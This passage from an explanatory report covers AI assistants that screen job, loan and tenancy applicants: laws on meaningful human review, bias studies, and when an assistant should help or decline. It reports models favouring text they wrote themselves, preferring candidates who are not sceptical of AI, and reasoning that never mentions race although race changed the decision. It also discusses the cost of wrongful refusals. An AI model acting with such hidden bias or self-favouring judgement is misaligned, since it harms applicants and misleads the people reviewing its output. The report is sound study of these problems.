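If the profile is not a consumer report, the FCRA doesn't protect the applicant, even if the eviction concerns another woman with the same name. In 2021 the CFPB warned reporting agencies that matching records by name alone was not a reasonable procedure. It has since withdrawn that opinion too, but the agencies still have a statutory duty of accuracy. That duty would not cover the assistant's profile, and the landlord would not have to tell the applicant that the profile exists.

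A lender in the same position would have to disclose more. If it refuses a consumer loan partly because of outside information about the applicant, the FCRA requires the lender to tell her that she can ask what kind of information it was, even if the source was not a reporting agency. The Act has no matching rule for landlords, so the woman with the common name could find out about the mistaken eviction if a lender refused her a car loan because of it, but she might not if a landlord refused her a flat.

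## What counts as human review and whether it works

Employers, lenders and landlords that use AI often point out that a person checks the result. Under several of the laws described so far, such a check works in their favor, and some of those laws stop applying if the check is good enough. But a check can mean anything from spending half an hour on an application to clicking "approve all" once, so regulators have had to define which kinds count. Researchers have also tested whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes, with mostly discouraging results.

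### The parts of a meaningful review

The legal definitions differ in wording but point to four requirements. The reviewer must understand the output, see the material it is based on, have time to consider it, and have the authority to reach a different result.

The EU's 2018 guidelines on Article 22 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider all the relevant data. Her oversight must be more than a "token gesture". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats this test and adds that participation must be active and not just symbolic.

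A Dutch consultation paper, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. The Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance built on four pillars in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

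In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* does not list what a person must do for their involvement to count as meaningful. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reads the law as requiring someone with the authority to change the outcome to be actively and genuinely involved before the decision takes effect. On 31 March, the regulator, the ICO, released its fuller guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft for consultation.

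California's privacy regulations are the most specific about what counts as human review. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it and weigh it with other information, and must have the authority to change the result.

The requirement that reviewers know how to interpret the output is hard to apply to a general assistant. When an assistant rates an applicant 72 out of 100, that rating has not been tested the way a validated credit score has. An employer could train a recruiter to treat the rating as untested, but then she would have little reason to give it any weight.

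To see the underlying material, a reviewer has to open the CV and not just read the assistant's summary of it. Reviewers may also lack the authority to disagree. The management company that rejected Mary Louis told her it could not override her SafeRent score, so even a careful review by its staff would not have been meaningful.

None of these European, British or Californian texts sets a minimum time for human review, although Colorado's new rules treat the time a recruiter spends as evidence of whether a score shaped her decision. Even without a minimum, dividing the time spent by the number of cases often shows whether a recruiter could have properly reviewed each one.

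### Nine seconds for each application

Suppose an assistant has assessed 400 applications, recommending 20 and rejecting 380, and a recruiter has one hour to check the results. She can spend nine seconds on each application. At 240 words a minute, that is enough to read 36 words, which would cover a name, a job title and the assistant's verdict. Reading a 600-word CV takes two and a half minutes, so reading all 400 at that length would take almost 17 hours.

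This recruiter may be competent and free to overrule the assistant, but she can't consider all the relevant data in nine seconds. The 380 rejections would almost certainly still count as solely automated decisions under Article 22.

She could instead spend the hour reading 24 applications properly. Many recruiters would probably choose the 20 recommended ones, which would leave nearly all the rejected applicants without any review. A random sample of 24 rejections would be a better check on the assistant, but still a weak one. If the assistant had wrongly rejected 43 of the 380, there would be about a one in twenty chance that her sample included none of them. Reading the sample would also make no legal difference to the 356 rejected applicants outside it.

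The employer can make a proper review feasible by reducing the number of applications before anyone evaluates them. If the job legally requires a licence, the employer can ask for it on the application form, and that fixed rule might exclude 250 applicants. Reading the remaining 150 CVs would take a little over six hours.

### What a review changes in law

The legal effect of a review depends on when it happens. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* separates human involvement, which happens while someone is making the decision, from human intervention, which a person can ask for after a solely automated decision. If software alone rejects a job applicant, the employer therefore can't count her chance to appeal as human involvement. The appeal is a safeguard the employer owes her because the decision was solely automated.

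A meaningful review before the decision has quite different effects under different rules.

| Rule | Effect of a meaningful review before the decision |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is not solely automated, so the prohibition does not apply |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | The decision is not solely automated, so the special safeguards do not apply |
| California privacy regulations | The rules on automated decisions do not apply |
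| New York City, Local Law 144 | The audit and notice are still necessary unless the review reduces the weight of the tool's output far enough |
| EU AI Act | The system stays high-risk |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | The borrower can still ask for human intervention |
| Discrimination law | The employer, lender or landlord remains liable for the result |

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* notes that the AI Act requires more of the reviewers themselves than the GDPR does, because they must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

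If reviewing a decision frees employers from the duties, they have a reason to call almost anything a review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which fits what the ICO heard from employers about recruitment.

Even a genuine review may not improve the outcome. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful if the person has the power and position to monitor the system in substance. It is effective if it has a tangible positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The legal tests mostly concern the reviewer's position. Evidence is needed to show whether the reviewer improves the outcome, which depends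 partly on the kinds of errors the system makes.

### How language models judge applicants

Researchers usually test for bias with applications that are identical except for a name or another sign of the applicant's race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used 111 real CVs from the information technology category and asked several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a bare prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally.

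The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, despite the same warnings. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. With details about Meta in the prompt, the three commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

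Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. A manager choosing the best five of forty candidates is nearly as selective.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have helped a reviewer. The researchers looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when only the demographic signal did, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Deleting names would not have been enough either, because the models also favoured applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges over those affiliated with mostly white colleges.

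What did work was editing the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the model's internal activity for, say, Black and white applicants and took the difference between the averages as a direction, *u*. They then moved each internal state *v* along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, *b*:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The edited model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. In the four open models where the researchers tried this, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. A manager who uses an assistant through a chat window can't make this edit, though the assistant's provider could.

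### Why studies disagree about the direction of bias

More recent models have produced a different result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied the applicants' names and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant demographic difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference too small to remain significant after the correction.

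This finding conflicts with Karvonen and Marks less than it seems to. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias until they added details about the employer. The later experiment used newer models too, so the two studies can't show whether bias has declined or short prompts fail to reveal it.

Other studies have found bias in favour of white applicants. For an experiment on human reviewers, described below, Wilson, Sim and colleagues took realistic levels of bias from three embedding models. These models convert a CV and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. For high-status jobs, they favoured white over Black candidates 83.5% of the time. Embedding models are not chat assistants, so training meant to make assistants fair may never have affected them. By contrast, in *Auditing large language models for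 race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues found that language models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspect that efforts to correct bias during post-training caused this.

The type of model can't be the whole explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran list audits that all tested one application at a time but reached opposite conclusions about race. They also cite a study in which models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalised them when setting salaries. The studies differ in models, CVs, names and measures, so it is hard to identify a single cause.

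Some apparent biases are errors in the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, ratings of applicants with Black names seemed to drop by 0.32 points relative to the others. But the two groups had received different applications, and when the researchers compared equivalent ones, the difference was 0.01. Position in the list did have a real effect, with candidates at the top gaining 0.11 places in the ranking. This was at least as large as the effect of race in any of the comparisons.

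Their results also affect how an employer should test its own assistant. When four applications in one request differed only in the name or only in a hobby, the models ranked them as equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. An employer that pastes four copies of a CV under different names into one message will therefore learn almost nothing. It should submit each version in a separate conversation, alongside other applicants of varying quality, with the same prompt and job details that its managers use.

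### Applications written with AI

Language models can also favour people for reasons unrelated to race or gender. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one. After controlling for the quality of the writing, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own. GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it chose its own version about 91% of the time and the human version about 9%. The models did this even when human judges thought the human summary was better.

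Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the screening model to write their summary were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's self-preference gap from 82 to 61 points. Adding two small models with little self-preference and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30.

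The models in the main comparison saw only the summaries, usually under a hundred words long, so these figures are probably too high for complete applications. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested cover letters by 11 models, with and without the applicant's CV. Nine models made 414,000 evaluations. On a ten-point scale, the largest average advantage for any writing model was 0.45 points when the evaluators saw only the letter and 0.12 when they also saw the CV. The experiment compared AI-written letters only with each other.

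The remaining preference could still keep someone from getting a job. In the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker candidates. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop received the lowest ratings, which disadvantages people who can't pay for a better model.

The content of an application can have a similar effect. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared versions of the same candidate's CV that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most models preferred the other versions to the sceptical one, even though it was professional and constructive and mainly emphasised verification and human oversight.

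An applicant's writing tool is not a protected characteristic, so a preference for one tool isn't discrimination by itself, and New York's audit doesn't measure it. A human reviewer probably wouldn't notice the preference, because she wouldn't know which model wrote which letter.

### Loans and homes

Several studies of lending have found that models disadvantage Black applicants. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave models real mortgage applications and changed only the applicant's race, which they either stated or implied through a name and location. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants. The differences were larger for riskier loans.

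Bowen and colleagues also found that simple changes to the prompt reduced the problem. Telling the model to be unbiased eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the average gap in interest rates by 60%, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. Karvonen and Marks's warnings were much less effective than this once they had added details about an employer, so a lender would be unwise to assume that the instruction will still work once the lender's own policies and product descriptions are in the prompt.

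*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) compares five models with human lenders. Popick (2022) found that interest rates on real loans had an average racial gap of 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points), or about $390 a year on a $300,000 loan, before controlling for other factors. Three of the models had a gap at least that large when given only a short prompt that stated the applicant's race. With a fuller application, four had a larger gap than Popick found after controlling for similar factors. A lender would not normally state an applicant's race, so this test shows how a model uses race when the prompt states it explicitly.

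Vohra and Ravikiran, who signalled race only by name, found no clear difference in lending with newer models, but their loan-ranking test was not sensitive enough to rule out a small penalty. Equal results may also conceal bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a mortgage audit using 1,500 pairs of prompts with Black and white names, distinguishes fair outputs from bias that remains inside the model.

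Researchers have studied decisions about tenants less. Results from hiring and lending may not apply to them, since models have favoured Black applicants in some hiring tests and disadvantaged them in mortgage tests.

### How people respond to a biased recommendation

A reviewer might correct these biases, ignore them or pass them on. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with 528 people in the United States, who made 1,526 usable decisions about candidates for 16 occupations.

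For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, which helped disguise the study's purpose and showed whether participants were paying attention. Anyone who didn't choose him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants decided first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, which favoured neither group, moderately favoured one, or included candidates from only one.

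The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, were as follows.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate preference for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
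| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI, participants showed no preference. With a moderately biased AI, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. When the recommendations were completely one-sided, participants departed from them more, but still not by much. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Wilson's summary: "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

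Distrusting the AI's recommendations did little to reduce their influence. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, the probability of preferring white candidates for a high-status job still fell by 44.6 percentage points when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no significant difference.

The study has limits. The participants were online volunteers who received $8.65, and their choices affected no real applicants. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so using the AI to choose among them wasn't a mistake about any individual. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that people follow an AI's recommendation when it is obviously bad.

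But the tie also makes the result worrying for the law. A recruiter could understand the output, read both CVs, take her time and be free to disagree with it, and each of her choices would be defensible. The discrimination appears only when someone counts the choices across many vacancies, and reviewing one application at a time doesn't include that count. Participants also had about a minute for each qualified CV, almost seven times as long as the recruiter with 400 applications.

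To test a possible remedy, the researchers gave half the participants an implicit association test beforehand. This sorting task uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Those who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The finding needs further research before it gives employers a reason to buy such tests. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. Showing reviewers a running count of whom the AI recommends might therefore help more than a general warning.

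### Green's critique and better forms of review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to perform the oversight the policies require, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, as a result, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who signs off.

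Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan. A private employer has no comparable public process, but it could still be required to produce the evidence. None of the legal tests described above requires such evidence.

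The experiment by Wilson and colleagues supports Green's first point, at least for quick comparisons of similar candidates. In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the researchers argue that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough. They still see a role for people, who contribute flexibility, accountability and moral judgement.

This evidence also doesn't address the difference between checking a batch of decisions and hearing an appeal. A reviewer who handles one contested rejection has the applicant's own account of what went wrong and a reason to look for an error. Catherine Taylor, whom a background check had wrongly flagged, got help from someone in roughly that position. The case against human review is therefore weaker for appeals than for bulk approval before a decision.

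The order of the steps may also matter. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of slowing people down, including having them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. The task was to change meals to reduce carbohydrates, which is very different from hiring. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but participants liked them least.

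A recruiter could do the same by choosing her five candidates before she opens the assistant's list. She would save no time, because she would have to read all the CVs first. The assistant would be useful mainly for pointing out someone she had overlooked, and she should reread that person's CV before accepting the suggestion.

An employer that wants to keep the quicker method can at least measure whether its reviewers notice mistakes. It could add ten fictional applications from clearly qualified people to a batch of 400, label those ten as rejected by the assistant, and count how many the recruiter reinstates. If she reinstates only two, the review is not effective, even if the written procedure gives her authority to overrule the assistant. This test is easier to interpret than the number of times she overrules the assistant on real applications, because the employer knows the right answer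 for the fictional ones, whereas a careful reviewer would seldom disagree with an accurate tool.

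## Recognising the request and finding the applicable law

Managers rarely say that they are making an employment decision, so an assistant has to infer from the conversation that they are judging real people. It then has to work out which country's or city's rules apply, usually from even less information. Applicants may lose safeguards if the assistant misses such a request, but if it treats every CV as part of a hiring decision, it will turn away jobseekers who only want help with their own applications.

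### Five signs

A sign is strong if it occurs much more often in conversations where someone is judging applicants, workers, borrowers or tenants than in others that look similar. The strengths given here are judgements and have not been measured.

A request to evaluate a real person is only a weak sign that these laws apply, because most conversations about CVs involve one, often the user. Checking for this sign is mainly useful for ruling cases out. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that assesses only companies' accounts is not high-risk. The guidelines also don't treat comparing tender offers as selecting people, unless the comparison in effect selects or excludes a self-employed bidder. A user who pastes in quotes from six freelance painters and asks which is the best value may be comparing prices or choosing a person.

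The user's power over that person is the most informative sign. The Commission cites the imbalance of power between recruiters and candidates as a reason for treating recruitment systems as high-risk. Phrases like "our vacancy", "my tenant" or "should I renew her contract" show this power. Their absence is only weak evidence that the user lacks it, because many people paste in a document with hardly any explanation.

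A request for a score, rank or verdict is a moderate sign that the user is making a decision about an applicant. Jobseekers also ask for scores, so "rate this CV out of 10" could come from an applicant or an employer. A request to rank several people is a stronger sign, since applicants seldom have their competitors' CVs.

Many cases arriving together are a strong sign of a real decision, because people rarely have forty strangers' CVs unless the strangers sent them. But a small employer might paste in one CV at a time, and a landlord may have only three applicants, so one or a few cases don't rule out a real decision.

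An assistant's ability to act on its result can be a strong sign that a request involves an automated decision. Access to a company's recruitment mailbox is much stronger evidence than access to an ordinary email account. An instruction to send rejections to every applicant who wasn't selected leaves almost no doubt. It also makes a mistake more serious, because applicants may receive the rejections before anyone notices the mistake.

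### Four look-alikes

| Request | Real person | Power over them | Score, rank or verdict | Many cases | Assistant can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager with forty CVs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Applicant checking her own CV | Yes | No | Often | No | Rarely |
| Teacher's invented case | No | No | Yes | Often | No |
| Auditor testing past decisions | Yes, unless anonymised | Not directly | Yes | Yes | No |
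| Parent choosing a babysitter | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few | Rarely |

An applicant is usually easy to recognise because she writes "my CV" and asks how to improve it. An employer could pretend to be an applicant, but this would be difficult when submitting forty CVs.

The teacher's request is harder to recognise. She might give the assistant twelve fictional CVs for a class on recruitment and ask for a ranking to discuss. The ranking can't affect a real applicant, but the text may look just like a real batch. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually recognised a test when four applications differed only in a name or hobby, but a good teacher would write more varied CVs. Working phone numbers and links to online profiles suggest real applicants. If the teacher reuses last year's real applications, the ranking may still not affect anyone's job, but data protection law applies to the CVs.

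An auditor's request has nearly all the signs of a live decision, but the decisions have already been made. That is partly why the Commission would exempt a tool that audits anonymised hiring records. But if the auditor then asks which rejected applicants the company should invite back, the assistant is evaluating candidates.

The parent wants a ranking of real candidates for a job. But under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, people who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity have no deployer duties, and the GDPR's household exemption probably covers her too. A website that uses AI to rank babysitters for parents, however, is probably high-risk, because the Commission puts platforms that rank self-employed service providers for consumers in that category. The babysitters face much the same judgement in both cases, but the law regulates only the platform's. An assistant can therefore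 use the signs to recognise a judgement about a person, but not to establish whether a particular law applies to it.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, New York's Local Law 144 covers only people who have applied for a specific position, or employees considered for promotion. A recruiter who has an assistant search a database of old CVs for people to contact doesn't need an audit, although the Commission would treat a tool for this purpose as high-risk. The assistant would therefore have to know whether the forty people had applied, which the CVs themselves don't show.

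### How many flags are wrong

Suppose that 1,000 conversations include a CV, and that 100 of them come from employers judging applicants. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A detector designed to flag the employers' conversations has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of them and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly ignores 855 of the other 900 conversations and wrongly flags 45.

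The detector raises 135 flags, and a third of them (45) are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 conversations came from employers, the same detector would flag 18 of those and 49 of the others, so 73% of its flags would be wrong. The share of wrong flags rises only because employers are rarer.

A stricter detector might flag only conversations with CVs from several people. If this raised the specificity to 99% but lowered the sensitivity to 80%, the detector would produce 80 correct flags and 9 wrong ones. It would also miss 20 employers instead of 10, and many of the 20 would be small employers who assess one applicant at a time.

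The assistant could respond to the original 135 flags by asking a question such as "Are you choosing between these people for a job?" instead of refusing. If answering takes a user one minute, asking all 135 users takes 135 minutes. If a wrongly refused user loses 20 minutes finding help elsewhere, the 45 wrongly flagged users lose 900 minutes when every flagged request is refused. The question also lets honest employers explain what they need, and many of them could lawfully get help.

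This comparison leaves out the harm to applicants. If one in five of the 90 flagged employers answers falsely, 18 get a ranking that the assistant would otherwise have refused. But refusing would not reliably stop them, because someone willing to lie can also reword the request or try another assistant. So asking a question is often better than refusing when the assistant only produces text that a person can still check. Asking is less adequate when the assistant is about to send thirty-five rejections, since one false or careless answer could affect all thirty-five applicants.

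### What brings each law into play

Once the assistant knows that someone is judging applicants, it needs to know the relevant locations. These vary by law and only sometimes include the user's location.

| Law | What brings it into play | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The employer handles the data through an establishment in the EU, or offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour there | The applicant lives in the EU or is an EU citizen |
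| EU AI Act | The deployer is in the EU, or someone uses the output there | The applicant is an EU citizen |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The job is at an office in the city, at least part-time, or is fully remote but attached to one, or the employment agency is in the city | The applicant lives in the city |
| California privacy regulations | A covered business judges a California resident | The job is in California |
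| California employment rules | The job or the unlawful conduct is in California | The employer has an office in California |
| Illinois | A covered employer hires for a job in Illinois | The applicant lives in Illinois |

If the GDPR applies because of an EU establishment, the applicant can be anywhere. A company in Paris must therefore follow Article 22 when it rejects someone in Chicago.

Under Local Law 144, the location of the job or employment agency determines whether the employer needs an audit, but only applicants who live in the city must receive the notice. The law firm Littler complains that the city's FAQ "muddies" the position of employment agencies. Read literally, the FAQ applies the law to an employment agency in Manhattan even when the agency is filling a job in Chicago.

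The Illinois entry is the least certain. The statute specifies which employers it covers but not how far it protects applicants outside Illinois, and Illinois courts generally apply state laws to events that take place mainly in the state. The state's postponed notice rules might have helped clarify this. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) stresses that employers' duties under the statute remain in force without those rules.

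### A London recruiter, a New York job and an applicant in Lyon

Suppose a recruiter at a company in London is filling a post in its New York office. Thirty people apply, including a woman who lives in Lyon. The recruiter asks a general AI assistant to rank them and interviews the top three. The recruiter rejects the others, including the woman in Lyon, without reading their CVs.

UK data protection law applies because the company is established in London, even though the applicant lives in France. The law allows the automated rejection with safeguards, so the company must tell her about the decision and let her contest it.

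Local Law 144 applies because of the New York office. Since the recruiter relies solely on the ranking, the company needs an audit. The law requires the company to notify an applicant in Brooklyn for the same post, but not the applicant in Lyon.

The GDPR probably doesn't apply if the company has no establishment in the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, considers that such a company must target people in the EU, as well as handle their data, for the GDPR to apply. In one of the EDPB's examples, the GDPR doesn't apply to a company in Monaco that pays employees living in France and Italy, because managing staff is not offering them a service. In another, it doesn't apply to a Swiss university that accepts CVs online from students anywhere but doesn't advertise specifically in the EU. The same reasoning fits job applicants,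 although neither example concerns them.

Small changes to the facts could reverse this result. A recruitment agency that advertised its job-finding help to people in France would probably be offering them a service. If the assistant also tracked the applicant's online activity to predict how she would behave at work, that might count as monitoring, although the EDPB does not treat all online data collection as monitoring. If a Paris branch of the company ran the recruitment, the GDPR would apply because of the branch.

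The EU AI Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027, and whether they would apply here is open to argument. The law firm Faegre Drinker reads the Act broadly, warning in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) that a British or American company may be covered if it uses an AI recruitment tool to assess candidates based in the EU. But the Act refers to where the output "is used", and the recruiter uses the ranking in London to fill a job in New York. Recital 22 gives the quite different example of an EU company that has a firm abroad run a high-risk system for it. Article 2 also applies the Act to affected persons in the EU, but this more plausibly gives them rights than extends duties to every deployer abroad. On balance the narrower reading is better, though a cautious company would not rely on it.

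Only the British and New York rules clearly apply, although the applicant might expect French and EU law to protect her. The assistant had the advertisement, which placed the job in New York, and the CV, which gave an address in Lyon. It probably had no information about whether a Paris branch was involved or where the company had advertised.

### How well models identify the law

Language models tend to infer a country from the language of the question. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed American law in 74.5% of responses to English prompts and Chinese law in 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts.

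With no added instructions, the American models assumed US law less often, in 29.2% of their English responses. Most of the other responses compared several countries or stayed general. Real conversations also contain more clues than these prompts, such as a currency or an office address. Still, a British recruiter who asks in English for a quick answer could easily get American rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the location or state which country's law the answer covers.

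Models that answer questions about one jurisdiction's law accurately can still confuse the laws of several. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compiled 6,149 questions on the laws of China, California and Germany, including labour law, and tested models on about a fifth of them. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 98.3% of the time. In a harder task, the models had to match each jurisdiction to the correct conclusion for the same facts. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all of them correctly in 86.9% of cases, and GPT-5.6 did so in 43.7%.

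Some of that gap may come from the format of the task. The researchers kept only questions on which three other models, including GPT-5.5, agreed about the answer and its legal source, so GPT-5.6 is unlikely to lack the knowledge to answer more than half of the matching questions. The same selection probably removed difficult questions, so the nearly perfect scores on the simpler task may be too high.

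Classifying systems under the EU AI Act produces a different kind of error. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 339 scenarios, then had a smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, classify them using relevant articles from the Act. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found. A perfect score is 1.

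| Category | F1 score | Share of true cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 89% |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 88% |
| Limited risk | 0.65 | 88% |
| Minimal risk | 0.45 | 29% |

The model rarely missed a high-risk system, but it put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in a stricter category. An assistant that made this mistake would burden people making harmless requests. The errors arose partly because the Act sets no clear boundary for "limited risk". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) recognises only three levels: unacceptable, high and minimal. The scenarios stated each system's intended use and the user's role, but a manager pasting in CVs would state neither. A larger model would probably do better. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests a later step, judging whether a high-risk system complies with the Act.

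The assistant must also notice which facts are missing. *DLawBench* (2026) measures this in simulated legal consultations. For Chinese law, GPT-5.5 scored 0.635 on inquiry but 0.898 on covering the facts, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.414 and 0.824. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can tell from a recruiter's conversation which rules on automated decisions apply, so they are only indirect evidence.

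### Four policies when the jurisdiction is uncertain

An assistant's provider has to choose what happens when the conversation doesn't settle which law applies.

The simplest policy is to apply the law of the user's apparent location, based on her internet connection, account settings or language. This takes almost no effort and gives the right law for most local employers, but in the London case it would miss the New York audit. It also fails when a manager is travelling, and if the assistant relied on language, a manager writing in English from Berlin could get American rules.

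The assistant could instead follow the affected person's location. This puts the people with the most to lose first and matches California's privacy regulations, but it would wrongly apply the GDPR to the London company and again miss the New York audit. It could also give thirty applicants for one post several different sets of safeguards. The assistant would have to use home addresses, which an employer may have good reason to remove because they can act as a proxy for race.

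A provider that wanted to avoid determining the location would have to apply all of these rules together, because none of them is the strictest in every case. Article 22 can forbid a rejection that New York would allow after an audit, while New York can require an audit for a decision that Article 22 doesn't cover because a person made it. Under the combined rules, a café owner in Leeds would need a New York audit before getting help with six applications, and could not use the automated decisions that the UK Parliament chose to allow in 2025.

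This policy applies one country's law to people in other countries who have no say in it. Large employers could pay for the audit, but the café owner would probably give up or use a less careful assistant. The best argument for the policy is that it would benefit applicants in places with weak protection. Even there, a private company would be deciding how much protection local employers must provide.

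The fourth policy is a common core of safeguards that are useful almost everywhere. The employer uses job-related criteria, leaves out sensitive data, tells applicants about the AI, has someone read each application before rejecting it, and records the reasons. If that person genuinely reads the application, the decision would generally fall outside Article 22, the UK's special safeguards and California's privacy regulations. This policy also applies some values in places that don't require them, since many places allow an employer to reject a CV unread, but following it costs much less than an audit.

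The main danger is that a user will mistake the core for full compliance. In the London case, the core would improve the treatment of all thirty applicants, but the company could still need its New York audit if the ranking still carried enough weight in the decision. The core therefore works best as a default, with local requirements added when the conversation shows that they apply. Here the job advertisement already mentions New York. If it didn't, the assistant could ask where the job and the employer are based, which would identify most of the laws in the table above.

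## When to help, redirect or decline

Once an assistant has recognised that someone is judging applicants, and has some idea of which law applies, it can answer as asked, answer and state the legal condition, change the task so that a person still judges, or refuse. A provider could adopt any of these as its general policy, but each suits some rules better than others. The right choice also depends on whether the user wants facts about the applicants or wants the assistant to reject them.

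### Four general positions

One reason to answer as asked is that the assistant knows little about the user's situation. A manager who asks for the best five of forty CVs may intend to read them all herself, in which case her request may well be lawful. She and her employer bear the legal duties and can take legal advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, says an assistant should assume best intentions when a request is ambiguous. For example, it should answer a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods, even though a thief could use the same information. OpenAI treats that as misuse by a person, not a fault in the model.

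This argument is weaker when the user doesn't know the rules, as many HR professionals don't, and when someone else suffers from the mistake. A manager can also get a clear choice between candidates when there is no good reason for one. Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably abstain when two candidates are equally qualified.

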